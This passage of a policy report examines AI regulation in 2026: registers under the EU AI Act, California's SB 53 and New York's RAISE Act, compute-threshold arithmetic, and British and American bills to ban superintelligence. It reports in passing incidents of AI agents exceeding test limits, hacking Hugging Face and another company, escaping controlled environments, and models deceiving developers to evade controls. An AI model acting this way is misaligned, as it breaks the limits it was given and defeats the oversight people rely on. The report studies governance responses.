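AI laboratories also lack most of the other conditions that favoured the biologists' moratorium. Private investors pay for most of their work and expect a return. Supporters most want to stop automated AI research, which is close to the centre of the companies' plans, whereas the biologists postponed only a few experiments. Governments also see AI as a source of national power, but few saw gene splicing that way in 1974. The one clear advantage today is that there are few frontier developers, so each can more easily watch the others.

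Biologists became less disciplined about these limits once there was money to be made. In 1977 *Science* reported that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, competing with other groups to clone the insulin gene, had used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved version. NIH had influence over the team because it paid for such research and knew who was doing it. Governments do not fund most frontier AI training, so they need mandatory reports from developers to know who is doing it.

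## Registers of developers, computing power, models and incidents

A register shows a government who has the means to take a forbidden step before anyone takes it, whereas a pledge shows only what a company says it will do. Companies have to report even if they never made a pledge. Registers differ in what they list.

| Entries | What a government learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Whom to question, inspect or order to stop | New York's RAISE Act |
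| Computing power | Where a large training run could take place | US executive order of 2023, since revoked |
| Models or training runs | What companies have built or are about to build | EU AI Act |
| Incidents | What has already gone wrong | California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act |

Current registration laws leave out computing power. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required owners of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second to report each cluster's location and capacity. A cluster of that size, running at 40% of capacity, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. A cluster a quarter as large could do the same work in just under four months without having to be reported. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its rules for regular reports. The British bill of September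 2026 would revive the idea with a register of compute providers.

### Reporting duties in force or about to start

| Law | Who reports | What and when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP | The model, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will; serious incidents, without undue delay | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
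| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days; large developers also summarise risks from internal use, normally every three months | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours; large developers also register and summarise risks from internal use, normally every three months | $1,000 a day for not registering; up to $1 million for other failures and $3 million for repeats, for large developers |
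| China, generative AI measures | Providers of public services able to sway opinion or mobilise people | A security assessment and details of the algorithm, in practice before launch | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service |

The EU law is the only one of the four under which a government may learn of a particular model before it exists. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk, a risk large enough to affect the whole European market. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will reach the threshold. Companies reserve chips for large runs well in advance, so they usually know before training ends. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds,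 such as how many businesses use it. *Article 52 procedure* also requires the Commission to keep a public list of these models, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, these duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to impose fines a year later, and it can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. But the law mainly covers models that reach the European market, so a company that trained a model only to do its own research might never have to notify anyone.

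New York has the clearest register of developers. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement.

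The section gives officials no grounds for refusing a company that files the required information, even though the requirement sounds like a licence. The company files a statement of its names, addresses, contacts and main owners, and renews it every two years or when something important changes. The statement does not have to list models, chips or planned training runs, so the state will know how to contact companies but will not learn from this register what they are doing.

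The revenue test leaves another gap. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue would not have to register, even if it were training the most powerful model in the world. It would still have to report critical safety incidents. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) cover any developer that has trained or begun training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, not only large developers, although The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the law as applying to large developers. The fines for failing to report apply only to large developers.

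Those fines are small. A company that refused to register for a whole year would owe $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company on the list. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. The attorney general may seek the larger penalties for false statements, missing reports or breaches of a company's own safety framework. A laboratory that expected a decisive advantage from a secret project could easily afford any of these sums. The EU fine is harder to ignore because it could reach €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

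The quarterly summaries of internal risk are more useful to a government considering a halt, because they concern models the public has never seen, but they arrive late. The National Law Review reports that companies must file within 30 days of the end of each quarter, so New York might not hear until the end of April about a risk that a company assessed on 1 January. A lot can change in four months, as it did when Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose rapidly.

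California's law has been in force since January 2026. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* notes that it uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as New York's, but it has no register of developers. Illinois will add independent audits in 2027. Mondaq also points out that separate state laws conflict with the Trump administration's desire for a single federal law. New York has partly prepared for this by letting its officials accept reports made under a federal rule that is at least as strict, if they receive copies.

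China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require providers of services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator. Much of the assessment concerns whether a model produces politically forbidden content. The regulator had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024, far more than the number of frontier models, because the requirements depend on what a service does rather than on training compute. The measures exempt research that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. Chinese officials can therefore effectively keep a chatbot off the market, but they would not learn from this register about a dangerous model in a laboratory.

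### Where a compute line falls

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, pre-training compute is

6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and well below the American threshold of 10²⁶. The developer must notify the European Commission if it plans to offer the model in Europe, but the model does not bring the developer under the laws of California or New York. Training the model on five times as much data would use 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still below the American threshold.

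Reinforcement learning adds to the computing power used in pre-training. It takes roughly 8 × parameters × tokens FLOP, because each token requires about two operations per parameter to generate and about six to train on. For the model in the example, generating and training on 5 trillion tokens would add 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and bring the total to 2.6 × 10²⁵. Reaching 10²⁶ would take about 51 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning, which would use more than four times as much computing power as pre-training.

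New York's definition explicitly counts computing power used for reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and other material changes towards the threshold. The preamble to the EU law also counts computing power used to generate synthetic training data, which the New York text does not mention. This difference matters because a developer can train a small model on data generated by a large one. The small model may then gain skills that would otherwise have taken far more computation, while its own training stays below the threshold.

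Even when the law counts every operation, reinforcement learning makes a compute threshold less useful as an early warning. A developer has to plan a large pre-training run months ahead, but it can extend reinforcement learning for as long as the results keep improving, so it may not know in advance that a model will cross the threshold. An update could also push a released model over it. Reinforcement learning may also improve dangerous skills such as hacking by more than its share of the total computation would suggest.

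A register based on training compute does not count computing power used at run time. If the example model reasons for a million tokens instead of a thousand, one answer takes 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP instead of 4 × 10¹⁴. The longer answer may be much better, but the training compute is the same. If 30,000 copies of the model, the number of agents on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, each produced 50 tokens a second for a year, they would use about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the whole pre-training run.

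Better algorithms further weaken thresholds based on computing power. If they cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP would take only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. The American laws would no longer cover a new model with that capability, and the EU law would barely cover it. The Commission can revise its threshold without a new act of the European Parliament, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains. From 2028, New York's officials can recommend changes to the legislature in an annual report.

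A compute threshold is still a sensible way to decide who must report, because a mistake does little harm. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork. The threshold is a much worse way to decide what to forbid, since a ban would stop that harmless model and allow a more dangerous one just below the threshold. Regulators could also use a register to collect the missing information, including how much computing power a company uses to run models for its own research. New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it might not need a new law.

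### Which incidents count

Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of concluding that it has occurred or having enough facts to reasonably believe so. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report suspected incidents too.

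The definition of an incident is much narrower than the short deadline suggests. It covers four events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, results in harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
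- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A developer would therefore not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights under this heading unless someone was hurt. A government that hoped to contain the copies would want to know within hours, so a report made only after the theft had led to an injury would be of little use.

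The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is also hard to classify. Nobody is known to have been injured, and the agents were taking part in a test, although the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. Whether the attack counts would probably depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how much danger this revealed. Even if it did, a 72-hour deadline would probably have started only when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, a week after it ended. Such a deadline speeds up reporting but not discovery, and a company that monitors its systems poorly will find fewer incidents to report.

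New York will keep most of the information it receives confidential. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, though officials may share them with other government bodies. From 2028, the office will publish combined, anonymous figures every year. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and details that could help hackers, and it may make companies more candid. But it also prevents other laboratories from learning promptly from failures they might repeat.

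### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI capable of cyberattacks. The body would also keep a registry of significant security incidents, which should eventually become public, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The scientists wanted frontier models to start out physically cut off from outside networks ("air-gapped") and under independent oversight. They also urged organisations that build or test such models to adopt strict containment immediately, without waiting for governments to create the body.

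*Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the scientists as calling some of the 2026 breaches "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that better sandboxes and procedures could have prevented. Yann LeCun, who did not sign, makes much the same diagnosis. A registry would be useful even if he is right, because engineers in other fields reduce ordinary failures by collecting reports of them.

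Aviation has a well-tested system for confidential incident reporting. Since 1976 NASA has collected reports from pilots and others about unsafe events, and the US aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. NASA publishes the reports without names. An AI registry could offer similar leniency for prompt reports, though anonymity would be harder to keep because there are so few developers.

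Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters a few days before the letter that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The act requires developers to report serious incidents and gives the Commission real powers over the European market, but it does not create a common containment standard for laboratories in America and China, or a worldwide list that all of them could learn from. The scientists' proposal would fill that gap only if the main AI powers joined, because a registry without China or the United States would miss most frontier developers.

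### The genome editing registry

Biologists already have an international register for a technology whose effects may be irreversible. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Such changes can pass to later generations. In March 2019 an expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) said it would be irresponsible for anyone to proceed with such clinical uses, and asked for a central registry. WHO launched the first phase of the registry that August.

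The registry lists clinical trials of human genome editing, including treatments that change only a patient's own cells and edits that children could inherit. It draws on a WHO platform that combines data from national trial registers. Anyone can search it to see who is running a trial, where, and for what disease. This makes it easier for regulators and other scientists to object before a trial is too far along.

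The WHO register depends on scientists reporting what they do, and WHO cannot order a trial to stop. China already had a trial register connected to WHO's platform, but He Jiankui entered his experiment only in November 2018, months after implanting the embryos. Chinese investigators later found that he had forged the ethical approval, so another registration requirement would probably not have deterred him. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

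Openness was more useful in the case of Denis Rebrikov, because the authorities knew of his plan in time and had the power to refuse it. Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said publicly in 2019 that he hoped to produce gene-edited babies. The Russian health ministry declared such work premature, and he did not go ahead without approval.

Medical registers are strongest when scientists get something they need in return for registering. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish clinical trials that were not registered before the first patient enrolled, so an honest researcher who skips registration risks wasting years of work. AI laboratories need chips, electricity and data centres, and access to these could be tied to registration in a similar way. If cloud companies were allowed to rent large clusters only to registered developers, a laboratory would find it much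 harder to stay off the register, and its entry could be checked against the cloud company's records.

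## National bans on superintelligence

A government can use a register to identify who could build a dangerous system, but it needs a ban to punish them for trying. In September 2026, legislators in London and Washington introduced bills that would make it a crime to develop superintelligence. Neither bill had become law by early December. Prosecutors cannot wait until a superintelligence exists to act, so both bills also restrict earlier steps. These restrictions would affect laboratories long before the ban itself did.

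### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The May 2026 draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, has 42 clauses, but the version that Parliament debates may differ in detail.

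The draft defines a system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not depend on intelligence, so a system that outperformed every mathematician but lacked this ability would be legal, while a narrow hacking system that could disable the army's communications might be illegal.

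This avoids having to measure AI against human intelligence but creates other problems. It is unclear whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one. Ordinary criminals often circumvent the police, so a court would have to rely heavily on the words "serious damage". Nobody could safely and fully test whether a system meets the definition. The draft therefore attaches most of its duties to three kinds of "precursor", which officials could detect earlier.

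| Precursor | What the draft names | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Compute, meaning the capacity of chips designed mainly for AI | Suppliers keep records of their customers and report to the government |
| Skills | Cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money, developing weapons and other high-risk technology | Developers must take official precautions against improving them |
| Accelerants | Automated AI research | A crime in itself |

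A skill counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction. The Home Secretary could add skills and accelerants if both houses of Parliament approved. The official precautions would include filtering training data and making sure reinforcement learning does not reward the four skills.

The main offence, in clause 7, has two versions. One requires intent: the person must have deliberately done work designed to develop a superintelligence or to make one easier to develop. The other requires only reckless disregard, so prosecutors would have to show that the work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence, and that the person ignored this risk or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same expertise would have stopped. A court would presume a substantial risk if the work had materially improved one of the four skills, and a relevant breach of the official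 precautions would establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary.

The most serious objection to the draft is that clause 7 could cover ordinary research. It counts any work designed to materially improve one of the four skills as helping to develop superintelligence. For example, a security company might train a model to break into its clients' networks without human help, to find weaknesses before criminals do. The company would be deliberately improving a named skill, and a good purpose is no defence to the intentional offence. The draft requires the government to justify its precautions in a published assessment, review them at least every six months and keep the burden proportionate to the risk, but these requirements do not narrow the offence.

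Safety testing faces the same difficulty. Evaluators sometimes train a model further to find out how dangerous it could become, and the draft contains no licence or exemption for this. It also binds the Crown, so scientists at the government's AI Security Institute would have no automatic protection. British law does make such exemptions for other dangerous technologies. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996, for example, allows work on toxic chemicals to protect people from them. A similar exemption for licensed evaluators would remove much of this objection and weaken the ban only slightly.

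The register in clause 12 would list companies that supply compute. Each listed supplier would record who uses its chips, how much they use and, as far as it knows, for what purpose. It would also regularly report its largest customers. Any supplier, listed or not, would have to report any customer it suspected of committing an offence. British officials would then know about computing power as well as developers, which current reporting laws do not achieve.

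### Life sentences and the people who could face them

An individual who committed the main offence could go to prison for life, which is also the maximum sentence in British law for making a chemical weapon. A company could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or £18 million if that is greater. A company with a turnover of £20 billion would risk a fine of £2 billion, plus up to about £2.7 million for each further day the offence continued. Automated AI research carries the same penalties as work on superintelligence.

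The court would also have to order the destruction of the weights, code, data and hardware involved, except anything investigators need as evidence. This may be the most useful penalty for an irreversible step, because a fine leaves the dangerous model in existence. The order would not eliminate copies that have already been transferred elsewhere.

Clause 22 extends liability to employees at every level by treating anyone who takes part in an offence, or is partly responsible for it, as having committed it. Seniority affects only the sentence they receive. To avoid conviction under this clause, an employee would have to show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known what the work was, and took all reasonable steps to stay out of it. An engineer who guessed the aim of a project and kept quiet would not meet these conditions.

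The argument for punishing individuals is that a company can treat a fine as a business cost and pass it on to shareholders, whereas a chief executive has to serve a prison sentence personally. The risk is that frightened employees will hide their mistakes. To address this, the draft requires the government to set up schemes that protect whistleblowers and reduce liability for people who report accidents, within six months of the bill becoming law. The offences would take effect after three months, so employees could be exposed to life sentences without those protections for up to three months.

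Parliament would also need to correct some minor drafting errors. For example, the provision setting the fine for ignoring official precautions cites the subsection on the Home Secretary's duty to review them, but the offence is two subsections later.

Officials could act without waiting for a trial. Inspectors could enter business premises and test a company's AI systems without letting the company observe the tests. The Home Secretary could issue a suspension notice to stop a suspected offence. Under clause 29, the Home Secretary could order a company that had broken no law to stop using a system whose skills were approaching a dangerous level. Such an order could last up to six months, and the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament reasons for renewing it. The clause 29 power is probably the most practical in the draft, because it depends on a current danger rather than on proof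 of what a system might become.

### From a British ban to an international one

The later clauses treat the ban as a first step. Clause 32 would oblige the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide agreement to prohibit superintelligence and restrict its precursors, with provisions for inspection and for persuading other countries to join. The government would have to hold a meeting of ministers at least every six months and consult the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). It would also have to prepare for a superintelligence built by somebody else, rehearse those plans every six months and report to Parliament each year.

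The duty is to seek an agreement, which no British government could guarantee. The ban would apply even without one, so British laboratories would have to stop whether or not anyone else did.

### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on advanced AI and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

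The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence in those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from the day of the announcement, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under the later press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system must exceed human performance across most domains. Some existing models can arguably match people across a broad range of tasks, so the earlier wording might have banned them permanently.

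Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, explains that a system also counts as superintelligence if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a critical essay by a software engineer, points out that either condition is enough. A model with no general ability could therefore fall under the ban if it could design a sufficiently deadly pathogen. Including such a model is sensible if the aim is to prevent catastrophe, but it makes the word "superintelligence" misleading.

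The first condition is vaguer because it doesn't specify whether "human" performance means that of an average person or an expert, or how to count domains. Suppose a system beats people at 45 of 50 kinds of programming, mathematics and science, but at only 5 of 50 kinds of teaching, negotiating and caring for others. It exceeds them in exactly half of the 100 domains. If a regulator split one of the kinds of programming it excels at into two, the system would exceed people in 51 of 101 domains and become illegal. American courts can strike down a criminal law that fails to give people fair notice of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because it made judges guess how much risk an imagined typical crime carried.

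The pause has a clearer threshold. Stan reports that it covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier compute example would fall under the pause, even though California and New York would not require its developer to report anything. A cluster just large enough to have been covered by President Biden's revoked reporting rule, running at 40% of capacity, could reach the threshold in less than three days. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of possible medical breakthroughs. Smaller models could indeed continue, though some of them might be dangerous.

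The pause would begin immediately and end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, which could take a long time. The Department of Homeland Security took over most of its agencies about three months after Congress created it in November 2002, but that department mostly combined existing offices, whereas an AI department would have to hire scarce experts and write new rules. A president who disliked the law could also prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it quickly by appointing opponents of regulation who would set weak rules. A fixed list of required rules and a deadline for writing them would make either tactic harder.

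After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a system publicly. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could receive up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* defines as legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The sponsors compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Some of those are harsher, since Congress in 2004 set a minimum of 25 years for making an atomic weapon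 without authority. After a company was dissolved, its staff could still take what they know to another employer.

Sanders's office justified the bill by citing the summer's incidents, including one in which a Meta model hacked another company after a badly configured test gave it internet access. It also reminded the laboratories of their earlier promises to pause if development became unsafe, and said that none had taken meaningful steps to keep them. That claim was too sweeping on 3 September, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both suspended some training in August. The sponsors have a stronger argument that companies should not set their own limits. Roll Call quotes Casar as saying that relying on an industry's own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry".

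### A laboratory whose agents choose the experiments

Suppose a laboratory uses AI agents to improve its next model. The agents study earlier results, think of new training methods, choose which to try, and test those on small models. They run 2,000 experiments a month, each using 10²² FLOP. The director who told them to make the next model better at long tasks reads a weekly report and can stop them at any time. After three months the laboratory applies the best methods to its main model, which has already used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and finds that the model has also become much better at breaking into computer networks.

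| Charge | What a prosecutor would have to prove | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| UK, automated AI research | Staff deliberately set out to have AI do much of the research, and nobody approved the agents' plans before each important stage | Fairly low, since the laboratory's own records would show it |
| UK, recklessness | The work risked leading to superintelligence, and a reasonable expert would have stopped | Moderate; the court would presume the risk because a named skill improved |
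| US, breaking the pause | The laboratory worked on a system above 10²⁵ operations while the pause was in force | Low for the main model |
| US, developing superintelligence | The system exceeds people in most domains or could disempower humanity | Very high |

To prove the first British charge, the prosecutor would not have to show that anyone wanted a superintelligence or that one was likely to result. The director's supervision would not be a defence, because the draft requires a person to specify or approve the agents' methods before each important stage. Much of the research that Anthropic says its model Claude "leads" might therefore be illegal if a company did it in Britain. The charge would apply only once the Home Secretary had issued regulations naming automated research, as the draft requires.

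The laboratory could try to comply by having someone approve every plan. With 2,000 experiments a month, one person working full time would have about five minutes for each. The draft's definition of the four skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its requirement for approval of research plans does not. A perfunctory approval might therefore be enough to make the research lawful. Adding the same words to clause 6 would close this gap, though courts would still have to decide how much attention counts as real approval.

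The American pause has a different gap. Each small experiment uses a thousandth of the threshold, but together they use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month. Unless the law counted their combined compute, the agents could spend the whole pause finding better methods, as long as nobody applied them to a large model. The laboratory could then train a much better model as soon as the pause ended.

It is uncertain whether the bill covers the agents. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement. According to Roll Call, he also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify their own functions. However, Stan reports that the official summary lists self-modification as a warning sign. If it is only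 a warning sign, prosecutors might be unable to bring charges until the department made a rule. Even if self-modification were banned, the laboratory could argue that its agents had modified other models, not themselves.

Ganglani has the opposite worry, that the category is too wide. He notes that automated searches for better training settings, which developers have run for years, are a weak form of self-improvement. The British draft handles this better because its test is who decided on the research, so a person may choose a method and leave a computer to carry it out.

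American prosecutors would probably also have to prove what the laboratory's executives knew. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the government could not convict a man of possessing an unregistered machine gun without proving he knew that his rifle had the features that made it one. An executive could plausibly deny knowing that a model exceeded people in most domains, but few could deny knowing the size of their largest training run. The pause would therefore probably be far easier to enforce than the permanent ban that gives the bill its name.

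### If the work moves abroad

A national ban can move dangerous research to another country. The British draft applies only if a substantial part of the technical, computational or organisational work takes place in the United Kingdom. It would cover a London team that designed and managed a training run in an American data centre, but probably not a single London engineer who helped a large team in California. A laboratory that moved everything abroad would commit no offence, and it could continue its work in the European Union or China. The EU's AI Act forbids certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, but no level of capability, and China's filing rules exempt research that a company does not offer to the public there.

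Google DeepMind is based in London, but most frontier developers are American, so a British ban would stop little of the world's frontier development unless other countries followed. The American bill would have much more effect, but a pause would give Chinese developers time to catch up.

Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The sponsors want to pursue both a pause and an agreement. Their bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, and would use export controls to prevent its development elsewhere. Sanders compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles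 Times. Reagan did not halt the American nuclear programme while he negotiated, so the comparison supports seeking an agreement more than it supports stopping first. An American pause that took effect only when China accepted equivalent limits would answer the objection better, but it would allow development to continue until then.

### Debate in the British Parliament

Members of the House of Lords discussed an international moratorium on superintelligence on 29 January 2026, months before Sobel presented his bill. One speaker said that arms agreements ratified by over 98% of the world's nations had made the world safer despite their flaws, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records. The speaker also repeated Baroness Harding's argument about the philosopher Mary Warnock, whose committee proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos in the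 laboratory in 1984. No scientist could keep an embryo alive that long at the time. Parliament put the limit into law in 1990, with a maximum sentence of ten years, and it influenced rules in many other countries.

Warnock's 14-day rule is a good precedent for legislating before a technology exists, and for one country setting an example. It is less helpful for defining what to ban, because a 14-day limit is easy to measure. It also required British scientists to give up almost nothing when Parliament adopted it, whereas a ban on automated AI research would stop work that companies already find valuable.

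Ministers have generally replied to such concerns by pointing to existing regulators and the AI Security Institute. Three days before the debate, a minister answering a question in the Lords said that the institute gives regulators the information they need, according to Westminster Brief. Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, had already accepted in a written answer that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, has also warned of future autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control", as quoted by the House of Lords Library.

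The government does not support Sobel's bill. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported on the day Sobel presented it that ministers were "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks. Without government support, the bill has little chance of passing. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law because they get so little parliamentary time. Sobel argues that the bill will still force the government to face the threat. He is one of more than 125 parliamentarians who support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, though they do not necessarily all support a ban that carries life sentences.

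Sobel and ControlAI have also proposed a more limited measure, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let a minister order data centres in Britain to shut down as a last resort in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties support it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The amendment defines superintelligence as AI that can endanger national security on its own, escape human control and destabilise relations between states. Read literally, this definition requires a system to be able to do all three, so it is narrower than the one in Sobel's bill.

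An amendment to a government bill has a better chance than a private member's bill if the government accepts it. It also avoids most of the objections to a ban, because it makes no research illegal and needs no proof of anyone's intentions. But the power would be used only after something had gone wrong. It could not reach a system running in another country, and shutting down a large data centre might also cut off hospitals and banks that use it. A minister would need to know in advance which machines could safely be turned off, and a register of compute suppliers could help provide that information.

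### Prospects in the United States

Some employees of AI laboratories supported the American bill. The Los Angeles Times quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, also endorsed the bill in a personal capacity. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable agreement between the United States and China, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

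The Republican majority in Congress had struggled to agree even on much weaker AI rules, and President Trump is firmly opposed. He told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September, "We will only encourage superintelligence". He had just ordered his officials to call all AI "super intelligence", so he may not have meant what the bill forbids, but he also refused to "stifle" AI's growth. International policy was moving the same way. According to Forkast, all G20 members endorsed American-backed principles on 1 and 2 September that advise against creating regulators specifically for AI. The bill's new department would be such a regulator. Sobel wants Britain to put AI safety on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027, but Britain has endorsed these principles and would have to start from them.

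Sanders and Casar said that their bill should be a top priority if Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. The main obstacle would remain, because Trump is president until January 2029 and can veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, which would require many Republican votes. The bill will also lapse if Congress has not passed it by the end of its session on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

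Restrictions on data centres may find wider support. In March, Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that he and Steve Bannon, who agree on little else, both oppose the data centres. Many of their supporters worry more about local effects, such as electricity use, than about superintelligence. A construction halt would not stop automated research, because existing machines would keep running, but it would limit the compute overhang that could build up during a pause in training.

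Members of both parties also support milder measures. ExecutiveGov reports that ten House members from the two parties asked their leaders in September to speed up work on AI oversight bills, citing AI agents that had escaped from controlled environments. Such bills are more likely to pass than a ban, and could help enforce a later ban if they gave officials the right to inspect laboratories and data centres.

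## Drafting an international agreement

A laboratory can move its work out of a country that bans it, so most supporters of a halt eventually want an international agreement. Its drafters must decide what to restrict, and the main candidates are training runs, chips, capabilities and research. A limit on any of these would miss some dangerous work and burden some harmless work.

### What to restrict

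A limit on training compute covers the large runs behind today's frontier models, and a developer knows in advance whether a run will exceed it. The limit misses improvements that come from better algorithms or from letting a finished model reason for longer. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) discusses this weakness in existing laws. Most users would lose little at first. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), analysts thought companies could keep serving customers with existing models during a pause, and one expected growth to slow only slightly. Nvidia's shares still fell by 3% and Intel's by 6% after leading AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026.

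Chips are easier to control than software because they are physical objects that few factories can make. A limit on chips also works against a developer that lies about its training runs. But a chip that can train a dangerous model can also run a harmless one, and governments would have to find the chips already in use. If inspectors could not tell training from other uses, harmless users would suffer most. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that states might then have to switch their chips off and lose the economic benefits of existing models too.

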